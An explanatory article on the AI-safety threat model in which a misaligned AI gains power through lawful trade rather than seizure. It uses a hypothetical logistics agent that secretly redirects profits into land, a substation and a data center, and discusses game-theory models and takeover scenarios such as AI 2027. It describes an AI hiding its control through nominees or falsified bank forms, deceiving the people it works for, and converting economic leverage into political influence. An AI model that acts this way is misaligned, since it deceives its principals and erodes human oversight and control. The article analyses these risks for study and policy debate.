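# Misaligned AI gaining power through lawful trade rather than seizure

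## What would it mean for an AI to gain power through lawful trade?

Lawful accumulation means gaining wealth, property or infrastructure through voluntary deals, without theft, force or fraud against the other party. People and companies do it all the time. In AI safety, the phrase refers to a narrower worry, that an AI system with goals nobody intended could acquire a great deal of money, land, energy and computing capacity through such deals. Writers on dangerous AI have mostly considered seizure, which means taking resources or control without consent, by force, theft, hacking or blackmail. The victim of a seizure has a reason to call the police, but a seller who got the asking price does not, and it is not obvious who else would object or on what grounds.

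### Misalignment and power

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, but also counts the intentions of society as a whole. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes misalignment from incompetence with the example of a system that is built to make money on the stock market but loses money because it misjudged a share price. The loss is unintended, but the system was still trying to do its job. Misaligned behavior, by contrast, comes from the system's objective and typically looks competent.

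Not every misaligned system seeks power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to town A and none to town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the AI is not trying to acquire anything. Carlsmith expects capable planners with faulty objectives to seek power by default, because power helps with nearly any objective, but he treats this as an empirical claim that could fail for some systems. The threat model here concerns the systems for which the claim holds.

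An AI could do all this without feeling ambition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. The system lines up backup suppliers, prefers to have its own computers and resists being shut down in critical periods, because all three help it manage the supply chain.

Power, in turn, is the ability to get what one wants across many different situations. Money is one form of it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into a formula. Their model agent moves between situations, or states, and a goal assigns a reward to each state. The power that a state *s* gives the agent is

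$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward the agent can collect from state *s* onward if its goal is *R*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over many possible goals. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

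For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If it can choose among nine states in total, its power is 9/10. The agent's power increases with the number of states it can choose from, whatever its goal turns out to be.

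Turner and colleagues proved that in models with certain symmetries, seeking power in this sense is optimal for most goals. Their proof concerns ideal planners in finite, fully specified models, and they make no claim about when real systems might behave this way.

The formula has no term for how the agent reached its current position, so it applies to lawful accumulation as well as to seizure. A power plant offers a buyer and a thief the same uses, except that the police will pursue the thief. The formula also implies that a purchase at a fair price does not by itself make the buyer much more powerful, since the buyer exchanges the options cash gave it for those the asset gives it. A buyer's power grows over the years because the buyer keeps earning income, and because some assets held together provide more options than the cash that paid for them.

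### An eight-year example

An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts over long periods with tools such as email and payment accounts, runs a logistics company. It finds customers, hires truckers and sets prices, and the company makes a good profit. The founders have authorized it to reinvest that profit as it sees fit. They are happy with their dividend and stopped asking about details long ago. Over eight years the agent uses several companies to buy farmland, an electricity substation and a data center, always at or above the market price and from sellers who are pleased with the deal.

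The agent, however, is using the freight business to fund a goal other than the founders' return. The example does not depend on what that goal is. Land provides room to build, a substation lowers grid power to a voltage that local users can take, and a data center houses the computers that run AI systems. Together they are most of what an AI would need to keep running and expanding without asking anyone, but the family that sold the farmland sees only its own sale.

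This example depends partly on the founders' permission. If the agent diverted money it had no authority to spend, that would be embezzlement, which is seizure, and the founders could go to court. The example therefore assumes that the agent has a broad mandate and that its purchases are also decent investments, so the founders have no loss to complain of. Even so, the agent is not doing what the founders think it is doing.

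A company's controller is whoever or whatever actually decides what it does, even if the paperwork names someone else. By that definition, the agent controls the companies in the example. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) uses a stricter definition, under which an algorithm controls a company only if it makes the decisions without human participation and its human creator can no longer modify it. The founders in the example could, on paper, still dismiss the agent or have someone change it. The looser definition suits the example better because the agent makes purchases for eight years and the founders never use that right.

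A few terms from company law and banking will recur. Several come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

- A shell company has no real operations and serves to hold assets or pass on payments.
- A front company has real or apparent business and hides who controls it.
- A nominee is a person or firm that appears in the records as owner or director but acts for someone else.
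- A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through other companies.
- Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the identity and background checks that banks and some other firms must make on their customers.

Official definitions differ a little. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, the international network of financial intelligence units, says a shell company also has no significant assets, so a company that exists only to hold title to a valuable farm would not count as one. The same study defines a front company as a working business that disguises illicit financial activity. In the running example, the money came from freight customers, so a front would have no such activity to disguise and could hide only the controller.

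Appointing nominees is lawful in most countries, as FATF and Egmont Group acknowledge, but the law focuses on whoever instructs them. CFATF's *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, says that a nominee director routinely acts on another's instructions and is never the beneficial owner. *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), guidance from the financial regulator of Nevis, tells firms to identify the natural person for whom the nominee ultimately acts. If an AI gives the instructions, there may be no such person.

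### Open, undisclosed and falsified

Take the purchase of the substation. The price, the contract and the seller's satisfaction can be identical in three quite different situations.

In the open case, everyone knows that an AI is in control, even though company records still name a company as the buyer, with people behind it. The founders advertise the AI's role, the agent discloses in its letters that an AI wrote them, and the seller knows it. An investigator would find no hidden controller. The agent's purpose could still be wrong, but ownership records wouldn't show that. Carlsmith allows for something like this in a footnote, noting that misaligned systems might at some point operate in the open, perhaps with human support or tolerance.

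*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, proposes corporations run by AI systems, partly because they would steer AIs toward acquiring resources openly, where the legal system can watch and, if necessary, confiscate them. The article also addresses the concern that such corporations would give a misaligned AI resources it could not otherwise easily assemble. It argues that without them a sophisticated misaligned AI would still want resources and would get them less visibly. This supports preferring the open case to the other two, but it is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well for years because good behavior is how it gains resources.

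The undisclosed case differs only in that the AI's control is hidden, and no law requires anyone to disclose it. The founders own the shares, so they can truthfully list themselves as the owners on any form, and no form requires them to say whether software makes the decisions. An investigator could still find traces. For example, several companies might share a lawyer, a source of funds or an interest in land near transmission lines. But plenty of human investors who value their privacy would leave the same pattern. Even a correct guess about who was behind the purchases would not establish an offense on its own.

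In the falsified case the deals are just as fair, but someone makes a false statement to a bank, register or authority about who the controller is. Suppose one of the buying companies has no founder behind it, and the agent has paid a stranger to sign a bank form as the company's owner. The seller of the substation has lost nothing, but the bank now holds a false document signed by someone the police can question. The agent has done more to hide than in the undisclosed case, but the signed form is also the best evidence against it.

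The division matters because measures that work on one case can be useless on another. Checking identity documents might expose the stranger who posed as an owner, but it would do nothing about the founders, whose documents are genuine. The boundaries between cases also depend on what the law requires buyers to disclose. If a country began to require all buyers of substations to state whether an AI controls them, the undisclosed case would disappear for substations there, because the agent would have to admit what it is, lie, or buy somewhere else. Such a rule can be worth having even if nobody checks the answers at the time, because an agent that buys there can no longer stay silent without committing an offense. The rule cannot help with an agent that is willing to answer truthfully.

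### What the model is easily confused with

When people discuss "loss of control" over AI, they usually mean takeover by a capable, misaligned system, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes, and they often do not define control or say what is lost. In the popular version the system hacks, threatens or kills, whereas in lawful accumulation a misaligned system gains power without coercion. An agent could trade peacefully for eight years and then use what it bought to seize the rest, but the model does not require this. At the end of the running example, the founders, the sellers and the government all have the formal rights they started with, but it is an open question how much those rights still let them do.

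A person using AI to get rich is different from an AI gaining power for itself. If a founder told the agent to buy the substation and could tell it tomorrow to sell, the founder is the controller and the agent is a tool. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classes the human version as misuse, separate from an AI's own power-seeking. *AI-enabled coups*, which introduces a report on small groups using AI to seize power, describes that danger as comparable in importance to AI takeover and the two threat models as pretty similar. Deeds, bank transfers and company filings would look the same whether the purchase was the founder's idea or the agent's, so an investigator would need evidence about who gives the instructions and, ideally, what happens when a human overrides one.

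The third related idea is a general drift of work and decisions to AI, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Thousands of firms hand over purchasing, hiring and investment because it is cheaper, and people end up with less say, although no single system planned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this over-reliance as "passive" loss of control and focuses on the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Lawful accumulation fits neither label well. A single system drives it, so stopping that system would stop the accumulation, which is not true of a general drift. But in the open case, the system does not need to evade oversight.

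### Where the idea comes from

The idea has come up several times but has not been the main focus. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, wrote that if others have resources, AI systems will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", though the chess-playing robot in the same essay robs banks, rather than trading, to get money for chess books and tutors. LoPucki warned in 2018 that an algorithm in control of a company would have an identity behind which it could trade and accumulate wealth, and he expected such companies to prosper first in crime. Carlsmith lists investing, selling goods and services, paying people and hiding behind a shell company alongside hacking and blackmail as ways a power-seeking AI might gain resources, and notes that the central route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means. By 2024, some people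 who work on AI risk were citing the same possibility as a reason for calm, arguing that an AI that can lawfully accumulate wealth may have little use for a coup. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models this as a small game in which a misaligned superintelligence that wants zinc for its paperclips will buy the zinc as long as the threat to punish theft is harsh enough and credible.

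## Why might a misaligned AI trade instead of seizing what it wants?

An AI that wants a substation can buy it or seize it. Seizing it saves the purchase price, but the owner and the police may respond, so the better choice depends on what they would do. Several writers have tried to work out when buying is the better choice. Most of them are responding to fears of a violent takeover, so they treat trade as the good outcome, but their arguments also help explain why an AI might accumulate power lawfully.

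### A game of trade or theft

The simplest version is the zinc game in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, which Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, revised in June 2026. The AI in this game gives no weight to human welfare. It moves first, and either pays the market price for humans' zinc or steals it. After a theft, humans either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example with a fine, a cap on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. Humans also lose something by punishing it.

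Thompson uses letters for the payoffs. With made-up numbers, the game looks like this:

| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 4 | a gain |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | 10 | −6 |
| AI steals, humans punish | −5 | −4 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. After a theft, humans lose 4 if they punish and 6 if they don't, so they punish. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, because it gets 4 from trading and −5 from stealing. If humans would instead lose more than 6 by punishing, they would tolerate the theft, and the AI, knowing this, would steal and get 10. The AI has the same goal in both versions, but it trades only if humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it.

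As a result, small thefts can go unpunished. If the stolen zinc is worth only 1 to its owners and punishment costs 4, humans don't punish the theft. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some offenses by AIs, as they tolerate some crime. An AI in this game would buy things their owners value highly and might steal things they value little. A government that expected many thefts might still punish the first at a loss to deter the rest, but this game is played only once, so there are no later thefts to deter.

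### When nobody can punish the AI

Thompson then drops the assumption that humans can punish the AI. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might evade or undo every sanction. If several such AIs exist and each dominates its own area, people can still move part of their zinc production to a rival's area, so the local AI has a reason to take only some of the zinc and leave enough that people stay. If a single AI dominates everywhere, people cannot leave, but they will produce less if it takes everything, so it also has a reason to take only part. The AI doesn't trade in either case, because it can take part of the zinc without paying for it.

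Whether it takes a part or everything depends on its patience. Suppose that taking everything yields 10 now and 5 in each later period, because people have left or stopped producing much, while taking a part yields 7 in every period. The discount factor δ, like γ in the formula for power, sets how much the AI values income one period later. Taking a part is at least as good as taking everything if

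$$\frac{7}{1-\delta}\;\geq\;10+\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta\;\geq\;\frac{10-7}{10-5}=0.6$$

If the AI leaves people enough to live on, it gets 3 less today but 2 more in every later period than if it takes everything. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values leaving people enough at 70 and taking everything at 55, so it leaves them enough. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are 14 and 15, so it takes everything.

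Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers would like to build AIs that care only about the near future, since these have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson points out that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would take everything instead of trading.

But the AI's patience protects people only while the AI needs what they produce. In the model, all later income comes from human zinc. Suppose the AI can run the mines with robots, so that its later income after a theft is 7 rather than 5. The threshold is then 3/3, or 1, and no discount factor below 1 reaches it.

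The AI trades again in the last of Thompson's cases, which he adapts from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI is too strong to punish, and it has only one chance to take from humans, so it has no future income to protect. But it cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced, and people who expect to be robbed produce only what they need for themselves. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, and people then produce the zinc they owe. They deliver it because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

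Suppose the zinc from such a deal is worth 4 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring humans is worth 2 now. The AI will pay in advance if the promise of later zinc is worth at least 2 to it now, half the zinc's value on delivery. A less patient AI will ignore humans, who will live at subsistence.

This credit arrangement protects only things that don't exist yet, so an AI could still seize existing farmland, power stations and data centers. The game also ends at delivery, so the AI has no chance to take its payment back.

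Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither credibly punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. This is an argument against assuming catastrophe, but it is weaker support for expecting the AI to trade. Of his four cases, only the first resembles an ordinary market with courts and police, and in that case humans are still strong enough to deter theft.

### What growth does to the incentive

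Thompson treats the cost of punishment as fixed, but an AI that keeps buying infrastructure might raise it. What follows is an inference from his model, not one of his results.

In the first year of the agent that runs the logistics company, cutting off its electricity would have inconvenienced some freight customers. By the eighth year, it has acquired, entirely through trade, a substation that supplies its neighbors and a data center that other firms rent, and a cutoff would hurt all of them. Suppose the harm to humans from punishing the agent has risen from 4 to 8, while the harm from a theft is still 6. Humans would no longer punish a theft, so the agent's trading has removed the condition that made trade rational.

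The result depends on humans still losing 6 to the theft. A bigger AI could probably steal more, and if humans would lose 9, punishing it is still worthwhile even though they lose 8 by doing so. Growth can also weaken the punishment, since a cutoff might barely affect an AI with its own power supply. If punishment left the AI with 5 instead of −5, it would steal even from people who were certain to punish it, because trading yields only 4. But growth can also make punishment harsher, since a court can confiscate more from an AI with large holdings.

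### Having something to lose

The idea that property gives an AI a stake in peace is central to the argument of Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start from the present legal position, in which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain a misaligned AI whenever it likes. The AI has reason to prevent this, and the company has reason to expect that it will try. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone:

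| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other side does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

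Salib and Goldstein rely on small contracts rather than a treaty not to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the treaty. If the law let AIs make contracts and own property, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could hold both sides to the deal. Each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, compared with the 5,000 a side could win by attacking. But an attack ends the game, while exchanges can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001.

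Cooperation depends on neither side knowing in advance which exchange will be the last. If both knew, the AI would attack instead of completing that exchange, since attacking would yield 5,000 and completing it only 3. Humans would foresee this and attack one exchange earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every exchange before that, so neither side would cooperate at all. Mutual attack also remains stable in the new game, because an AI that expects humans to attack does better to attack as well. Contracts therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

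The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if an AI is impatient enough, no number of exchanges would be enough. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ, now measured from one exchange to the next, is above 0.9994. An AI that makes a thousand deals a day could easily meet this condition. An AI that buys a farm every few months would have to be extremely patient, unless each farm was worth far more than 3. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that gains from trade must be frequent or large to outweigh a big prize.

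Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they may not apply to an AI. The people in these studies continued to need one another, whereas an AI might be able to replace its trading partners or copy itself until it outnumbered them.

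The argument therefore depends on humans continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI's wish to buy resources keeps the peace only until it has bought them. After that, peace depends on human labor being worth something to the AI. They think human labor could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost billing, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain its servers if its own computing time was worth more on other tasks.

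But this works only if the AI is limited by a resource people can do without. Humans can work for an AI that is short of computer chips without using up chips, but they consume energy just by staying alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. This is a problem for the running example, because people need farmland and substations too.

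### Risk, waste and the usefulness of law

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made a broader case for peaceful accumulation, including in a reply to Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Barnett argues that a violent takeover may fail, and that the AI may not survive the failure. Even planning one is dangerous, because each additional ally makes exposure more likely. War also destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. An AI that can earn wages and own property can buy what it wants, and an exceptionally skilled AI can earn more.

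Barnett adds that AIs would themselves benefit from law. Secure property would make it easier for them to plan for the long term. They would also become obsolete as newer models appeared, so they would have reason to avoid setting a precedent for robbing the old and weak.

The point about precedent is weaker than the rest. One theft by one AI would hardly change how other AIs behaved years later, so fear of setting a precedent gives that AI little reason to hold back. Barnett answers that the police would deal with a lone thief, while robbing humans as a group would require many AIs to agree, and they would not want such a norm. This assumes that the police can still stop a lone AI, which is the condition in Thompson's first game. The AIs might also adopt a norm that protects old AIs but not humans.

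Barnett thinks AIs lawfully acquiring most of the world's wealth would be far better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. Someone who cares about people keeping control could accept nearly all of this argument and end up more worried.

In Carlsmith's framework, an AI compares its best "rogue" option, meaning a plan to gain power in problematic and unintended ways, with its best alternative. It considers how good the alternative is, how much it wants the power on offer, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad it would be to try and fail. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with $10 million. Even if she wants the money very much, she might keep her job rather than lie, steal, and then live on the run.

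A rough calculation shows how the parts combine. Suppose an AI values a successful seizure at 100, after subtracting for anything it dislikes doing on the way, a failed one at −80, and continued trade at 60. If its chance of success is *p*, seizure is the better option when

$$100p-80(1-p)>60$$

or when *p* is above about 78%. The more the AI can get by trading, the higher this threshold is. If trade was worth nothing to it, a 45% chance would be enough.

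One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects AIs to value the peaceful alternative at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. That seems too low for an AI that can own things. An AI that wants only paperclips can spend its wages on them, whether or not the people paying it care about paperclips. The low estimate is more plausible if humans are likely to confiscate the wages or shut the AI down, which is the problem Salib and Goldstein want contracts to solve.

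By Carlsmith's definition, the logistics agent's purchases might count as going rogue, since the founders never intended them to serve another goal. If so, this way of going rogue takes unusually little effort and risk. In the open and undisclosed cases, the agent doesn't have to forge a document or break into anything, and if a purchase turns out badly, it loses some money and carries on. An AI too cautious or too scrupulous to attempt a coup could still buy land.

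An AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways faces a much simpler choice, because it can all but ignore the risk of failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover assumes an AI like this, and that for weaker systems the outcome depends on details the classic case leaves out. Trade is therefore most plausible for an AI that is capable enough to run a business but not confident that a takeover would succeed.

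### Trade as a first stage

An AI that trades well may not stay in that middle range. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, describes how it might leave. By December 2027 in the scenario, a misaligned system called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could still switch it off. So it works within the existing political system and mostly follows the rules, breaking them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. Governments later set up special economic zones where AIs can build factories and robots with little red tape. Humans want this build-up anyway, and the AI cooperates with it. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

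This is a story, and its authors say they are not particularly attached to its details, so it is not evidence that trade would end this way. Agent-5 also deceives its overseers throughout, which makes its conduct worse than lawful accumulation. But the scenario is consistent with the models above, because Agent-5's goals stay the same while its need for people and their ability to stop it change. A commenter on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up with several rival AI companies, expects AIs to take direct control of resources once enough military power is on their side to keep others away. Before then, an AI waiting for its chance could behave identically to one content to trade forever.

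The English East India Company is a historical case of trade turning into rule. For its first century and a half, from 1600, it was mainly a trading business that kept posts on the Indian coast with local rulers' permission. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay an indemnity before it could trade again. In 1698 it bought the right to collect rents in three villages that became part of Calcutta.

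By the 1750s the empire had fragmented, and the Company had forts and an army of its own. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with the help of a general and bankers who had turned against him. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom it had also defeated, granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company, which had previously brought in silver to pay for Bengali cloth, could now buy the cloth with Bengal's tax money.

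In Thompson's terms, the Company traded with others while they could punish it, and took part of what they had once they no longer could. It did not bear out his hope that a dominant power will look after the people it lives off. It went on collecting taxes through the famine of 1769–70, which killed millions. Many of its officials wanted to make a fortune quickly and go home, so they had little interest in how productive Bengal would be in twenty years, whereas an AI might be more patient.

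The comparison is limited because the Company was armed from the beginning, had a European state behind it, and did not cause the Mughal decline on its own. Trading companies also did not always become rulers. The Dutch East India Company behaved differently depending on what its hosts were able to do. It conquered territory in what is now Indonesia, but in Japan it spent more than a century and a half confined to a small island at Nagasaki, trading on the terms of a government that could expel it at any time.

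That suggests one reply to the objection, which is that growth through trade is dangerous only if it outpaces people's ability to respond. Trade also makes humans richer, since sellers receive money and customers may receive vaccines or better software. If they spend some of the gains on backup power and on ways of shutting an AI down without hurting its customers, the loss to humans from punishing the AI need not rise from 4 to 8. But this would take deliberate effort, and individual sellers, such as a farmer who has just sold a field, have no particular reason to make it.

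Salib and Goldstein think AIs are less likely than it seems to use contracts to gain power and become more dangerous, because trade also makes peace more valuable and courts can threaten an AI that has property to lose. But their model covers only AIs of moderate power, for which war with humanity would be a gamble, and not an AI strong enough to be sure of winning. They oppose giving AIs rights to improve or copy themselves, partly because a sudden gain in power could upset these incentives. But the logistics agent would not need either right to buy another data center.

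Other AIs might also keep a misaligned AI from seizing what it wants. The economist Joshua Gans, whose 2018 argument Thompson summarizes, suggested that an AI bent on making paperclips might not try to seize everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it could not control. Rival companies' AIs would have reasons to resist, since they would lose whatever they owned in a successful takeover. Carlsmith thinks that other powerful AIs could prevent any single one from taking over, but considers them a poor safeguard for humans. The AIs could join forces, or each could stop working for the people it is supposed to serve. If these rivals are misaligned too, they will want land and power stations of their own. Even if they stop one another from stealing, together they might buy most of what people now own.

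## How could deals that benefit every party leave people without control?

A voluntary deal usually leaves the buyer and the seller better off, or they wouldn't agree to it. But they gain only compared with their other choices at the time, and the deal can leave other people worse off. Both of these can lead to people losing control. The four mechanisms below also work when the buyer is human, but an AI that kept buying for decades could benefit from all of them at once.

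### Costs that fall on outsiders

When the logistics agent buys a farm and builds a data center on it, the family gets a good price and the agent gets its site. The neighbors get nothing and may face higher electricity bills and less water. Economists call such harm to people outside a deal an externality.

Ordinary data center developers already cause disputes of this kind. In TechSpot's *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land*, opponents worry that rural grids can't carry such large loads, that utilities will put the data centers first, and that cooling systems will strain the water supply. Supporters want to spend the proceeds on schools and roads.

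Zoning rules, permits and lawsuits deal with some of these harms, mostly the ones people can measure. A neighbor can sue over noise, but not over one buyer now deciding what happens to the whole valley. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) argues more generally that anyone who acquires and uses resources changes the world for others, and can disempower them without giving them any orders.

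### A loss that every seller can ignore

Suppose 1,000 people own land in a county of 100,000 residents, and each owner would gain $100,000 by selling to the agent's companies. If most of them sell, the companies will dominate the county. Rents and power bills will rise, and the county government will be afraid to refuse its largest taxpayer anything. Suppose this harms each resident as much as losing $2,000 would.

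An owner who expects most of the others to sell will lose the $2,000 anyway, so she may as well take the $100,000. If she expects most of them to keep their land, her sale does no harm. Even if her sale is the one that creates the majority, she still gains $98,000 overall. Every owner therefore sells. Together the owners gain $100 million, and the residents lose $200 million.

An agreement among the owners wouldn't solve this, because each owner ends up richer even after bearing a share of the loss. The other 99,000 residents, who have nothing to sell, bear $198 million of it. They could pay 500 owners to keep their land for $50 million, or $500 per resident, much less than the $2,000 each would otherwise lose. But each resident would prefer to let the others pay, and the buyer can raise its offer. If each owner gained $500,000 by selling, the residents would need $250 million to prevent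 a loss of $200 million. In the undisclosed case, they might not know that one AI controls all the companies buying up the county.

The county as a whole is worse off, but a full accounting would include the buyer's gains. If the agent's companies gain more than $100 million from owning the land, they and the sellers could together compensate every resident and still come out ahead. But nobody obliges them to, and it is debatable whether a misaligned AI's gains should count.

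The example also assumes that every owner will sell if offered enough money. TechSpot reports that some farmers are turning down huge offers. If half the owners in the example also refused, the residents would lose nothing. But a patient buyer can make another offer when the farmers' children inherit the land.

### Suppliers that become hard to replace

Suppose the county runs an old power plant for $20 million a year, and one of the agent's companies offers the same electricity for $15 million. The county accepts and demolishes the plant. Ten years later, the contract is up for renewal, and power from anyone else would cost $30 million a year because it would require new lines. The company asks for $28 million, and the county agrees because that is $2 million a year less than the alternative.

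Each contract was better for the county than its alternatives at the time. But the first contract made the alternatives worse, and the county now pays $8 million a year more than its own plant used to cost. The company could instead leave the price at $15 million and ask for a change in the zoning rules, and the county would save up to $15 million a year by agreeing.

Governments can become dependent in the same way. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. When Ukrainian officials asked for coverage near Crimea so that they could attack the Russian fleet, Musk refused. Ukraine was better off with Starlink, but a supplier was now deciding where Ukrainian drones could operate. Bales mentions that critics have similarly accused China's Belt and Road Initiative and the financial institutions that the United States backed after the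 Second World War of using economic ties to gain power over other countries.

Suppliers often depend on their customers too. A power company with one large customer needs to keep it, though a supplier with income from many places is hurt less by losing any one of them. The county could have kept its plant on standby or signed a longer contract, but standby capacity costs money every year, and the savings from closing the plant start at once. Most countries also regulate the prices of electricity networks because customers can't switch. In Thompson's model, depending on an AI in this way increases what humans lose by punishing it.

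### From wealth to political influence

Residents can still vote to tax the agent's companies or limit how much land they own. *How to Count AIs* relies on this power to answer the worry that AI-run corporations would disempower people. Governments could tax these corporations and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and humans would still elect representatives and regulate AI. People work less when they keep less of their pay, but an AI may have no interest in leisure, so the tax might distort less than a tax on people.

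However, a rich company can lawfully influence those votes and regulations. In the United States, companies may spend as much as they like on political advertising if they don't coordinate with a candidate. They can also hire lobbyists, fund research institutes and buy newspapers. Federal lobbying costs about $4.4 billion a year, so a company that earned $25 billion could match all of it with less than a fifth of its income. Owning land can also help, as when the Florida legislature gave Disney a self-governing district after the company bought its site there.

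Money buys political influence much less reliably than it buys land. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on his 2020 presidential campaign and won a single contest, in American Samoa. If lobbying paid as well as its critics think, companies would presumably spend far more on it. However, influence is probably easiest to buy on questions that few voters follow, such as rules for grid connections or company filings, and those are the rules that matter most to an AI accumulating infrastructure.

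### How fast an AI's share could grow

A few billion dollars might be enough to dominate a county. Dominating the world economy would take a large share of the world's wealth, and compounding determines how soon an AI could get it. BCG's *Global Wealth Report* (2026) puts the world's net wealth at $550 trillion in 2025, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports an estimate from the McKinsey Global Institute of $570 trillion for households. An AI that controls $10 billion would start with about 0.002% of the total. If its holdings grow by 25% a year and the world's wealth grows by 5%, its share after *t* years is

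$$s(t)=\frac{10}{550{,}000}\left(\frac{1.25}{1.05}\right)^{t}$$

with both amounts in billions of dollars. Solving for *t* gives the first row of this table, and the second row shows the same calculation for an AI that doubles its holdings every year.

| Growth of the AI's holdings | Years to 1% of world wealth | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 36 | 49 |
| 100% a year | 10 | 13 |

The AI would attract little attention for most of this time. Growing at 25% a year, it would have about $870 billion after 20 years, as much as a very large company has today, but only 0.06% of the world's wealth. Its share would later rise from 1% to 10% in just 13 years.

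The assumed 5% growth in the world's wealth is roughly in line with recent rates. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* found that personal wealth grew by 4.2% in 2023, 4.6% in 2024 and 10.8% in 2025, while McKinsey's average since 2000 is 5.9%. At 5.9%, the slower AI would need 38 and 52 years instead of 36 and 49. If the world's wealth kept growing at 10%, that AI would need 49 and 67 years.

The assumption of 25% growth is much harder to defend. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, is famous for returning just under 20% a year from 1965 to 2024. By then it was worth about $1 trillion, or roughly 0.2% of the world's wealth. A superhuman investor might do better, but it would face the same obstacles as it grew. It would make the best investments first, its purchases would drive up the price of the next substation, and its competitors would copy what worked. A freight company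 that already carries most of the freight also can't double in size by taking customers from its rivals.

There is also a limit to how much an AI can gain without making others poorer. If the world's wealth grew 5% a year, an AI that owned 20% of it and grew at 25% a year would take all of that growth. Beyond that point, everyone else would have to become poorer, or the whole economy would have to grow faster. An AI that doubled its holdings every year would reach this limit with only 5% of the total. The 13-year figure in the table therefore already depends on other people's wealth shrinking, and people might not keep selling on those terms.

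However, growth in the whole economy could speed up. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. They expect growth to accelerate until the economy runs short of machines, such as computers and robots. In the long run, physical capital and output grow at the same rate, so no investor can outpace the economy forever.

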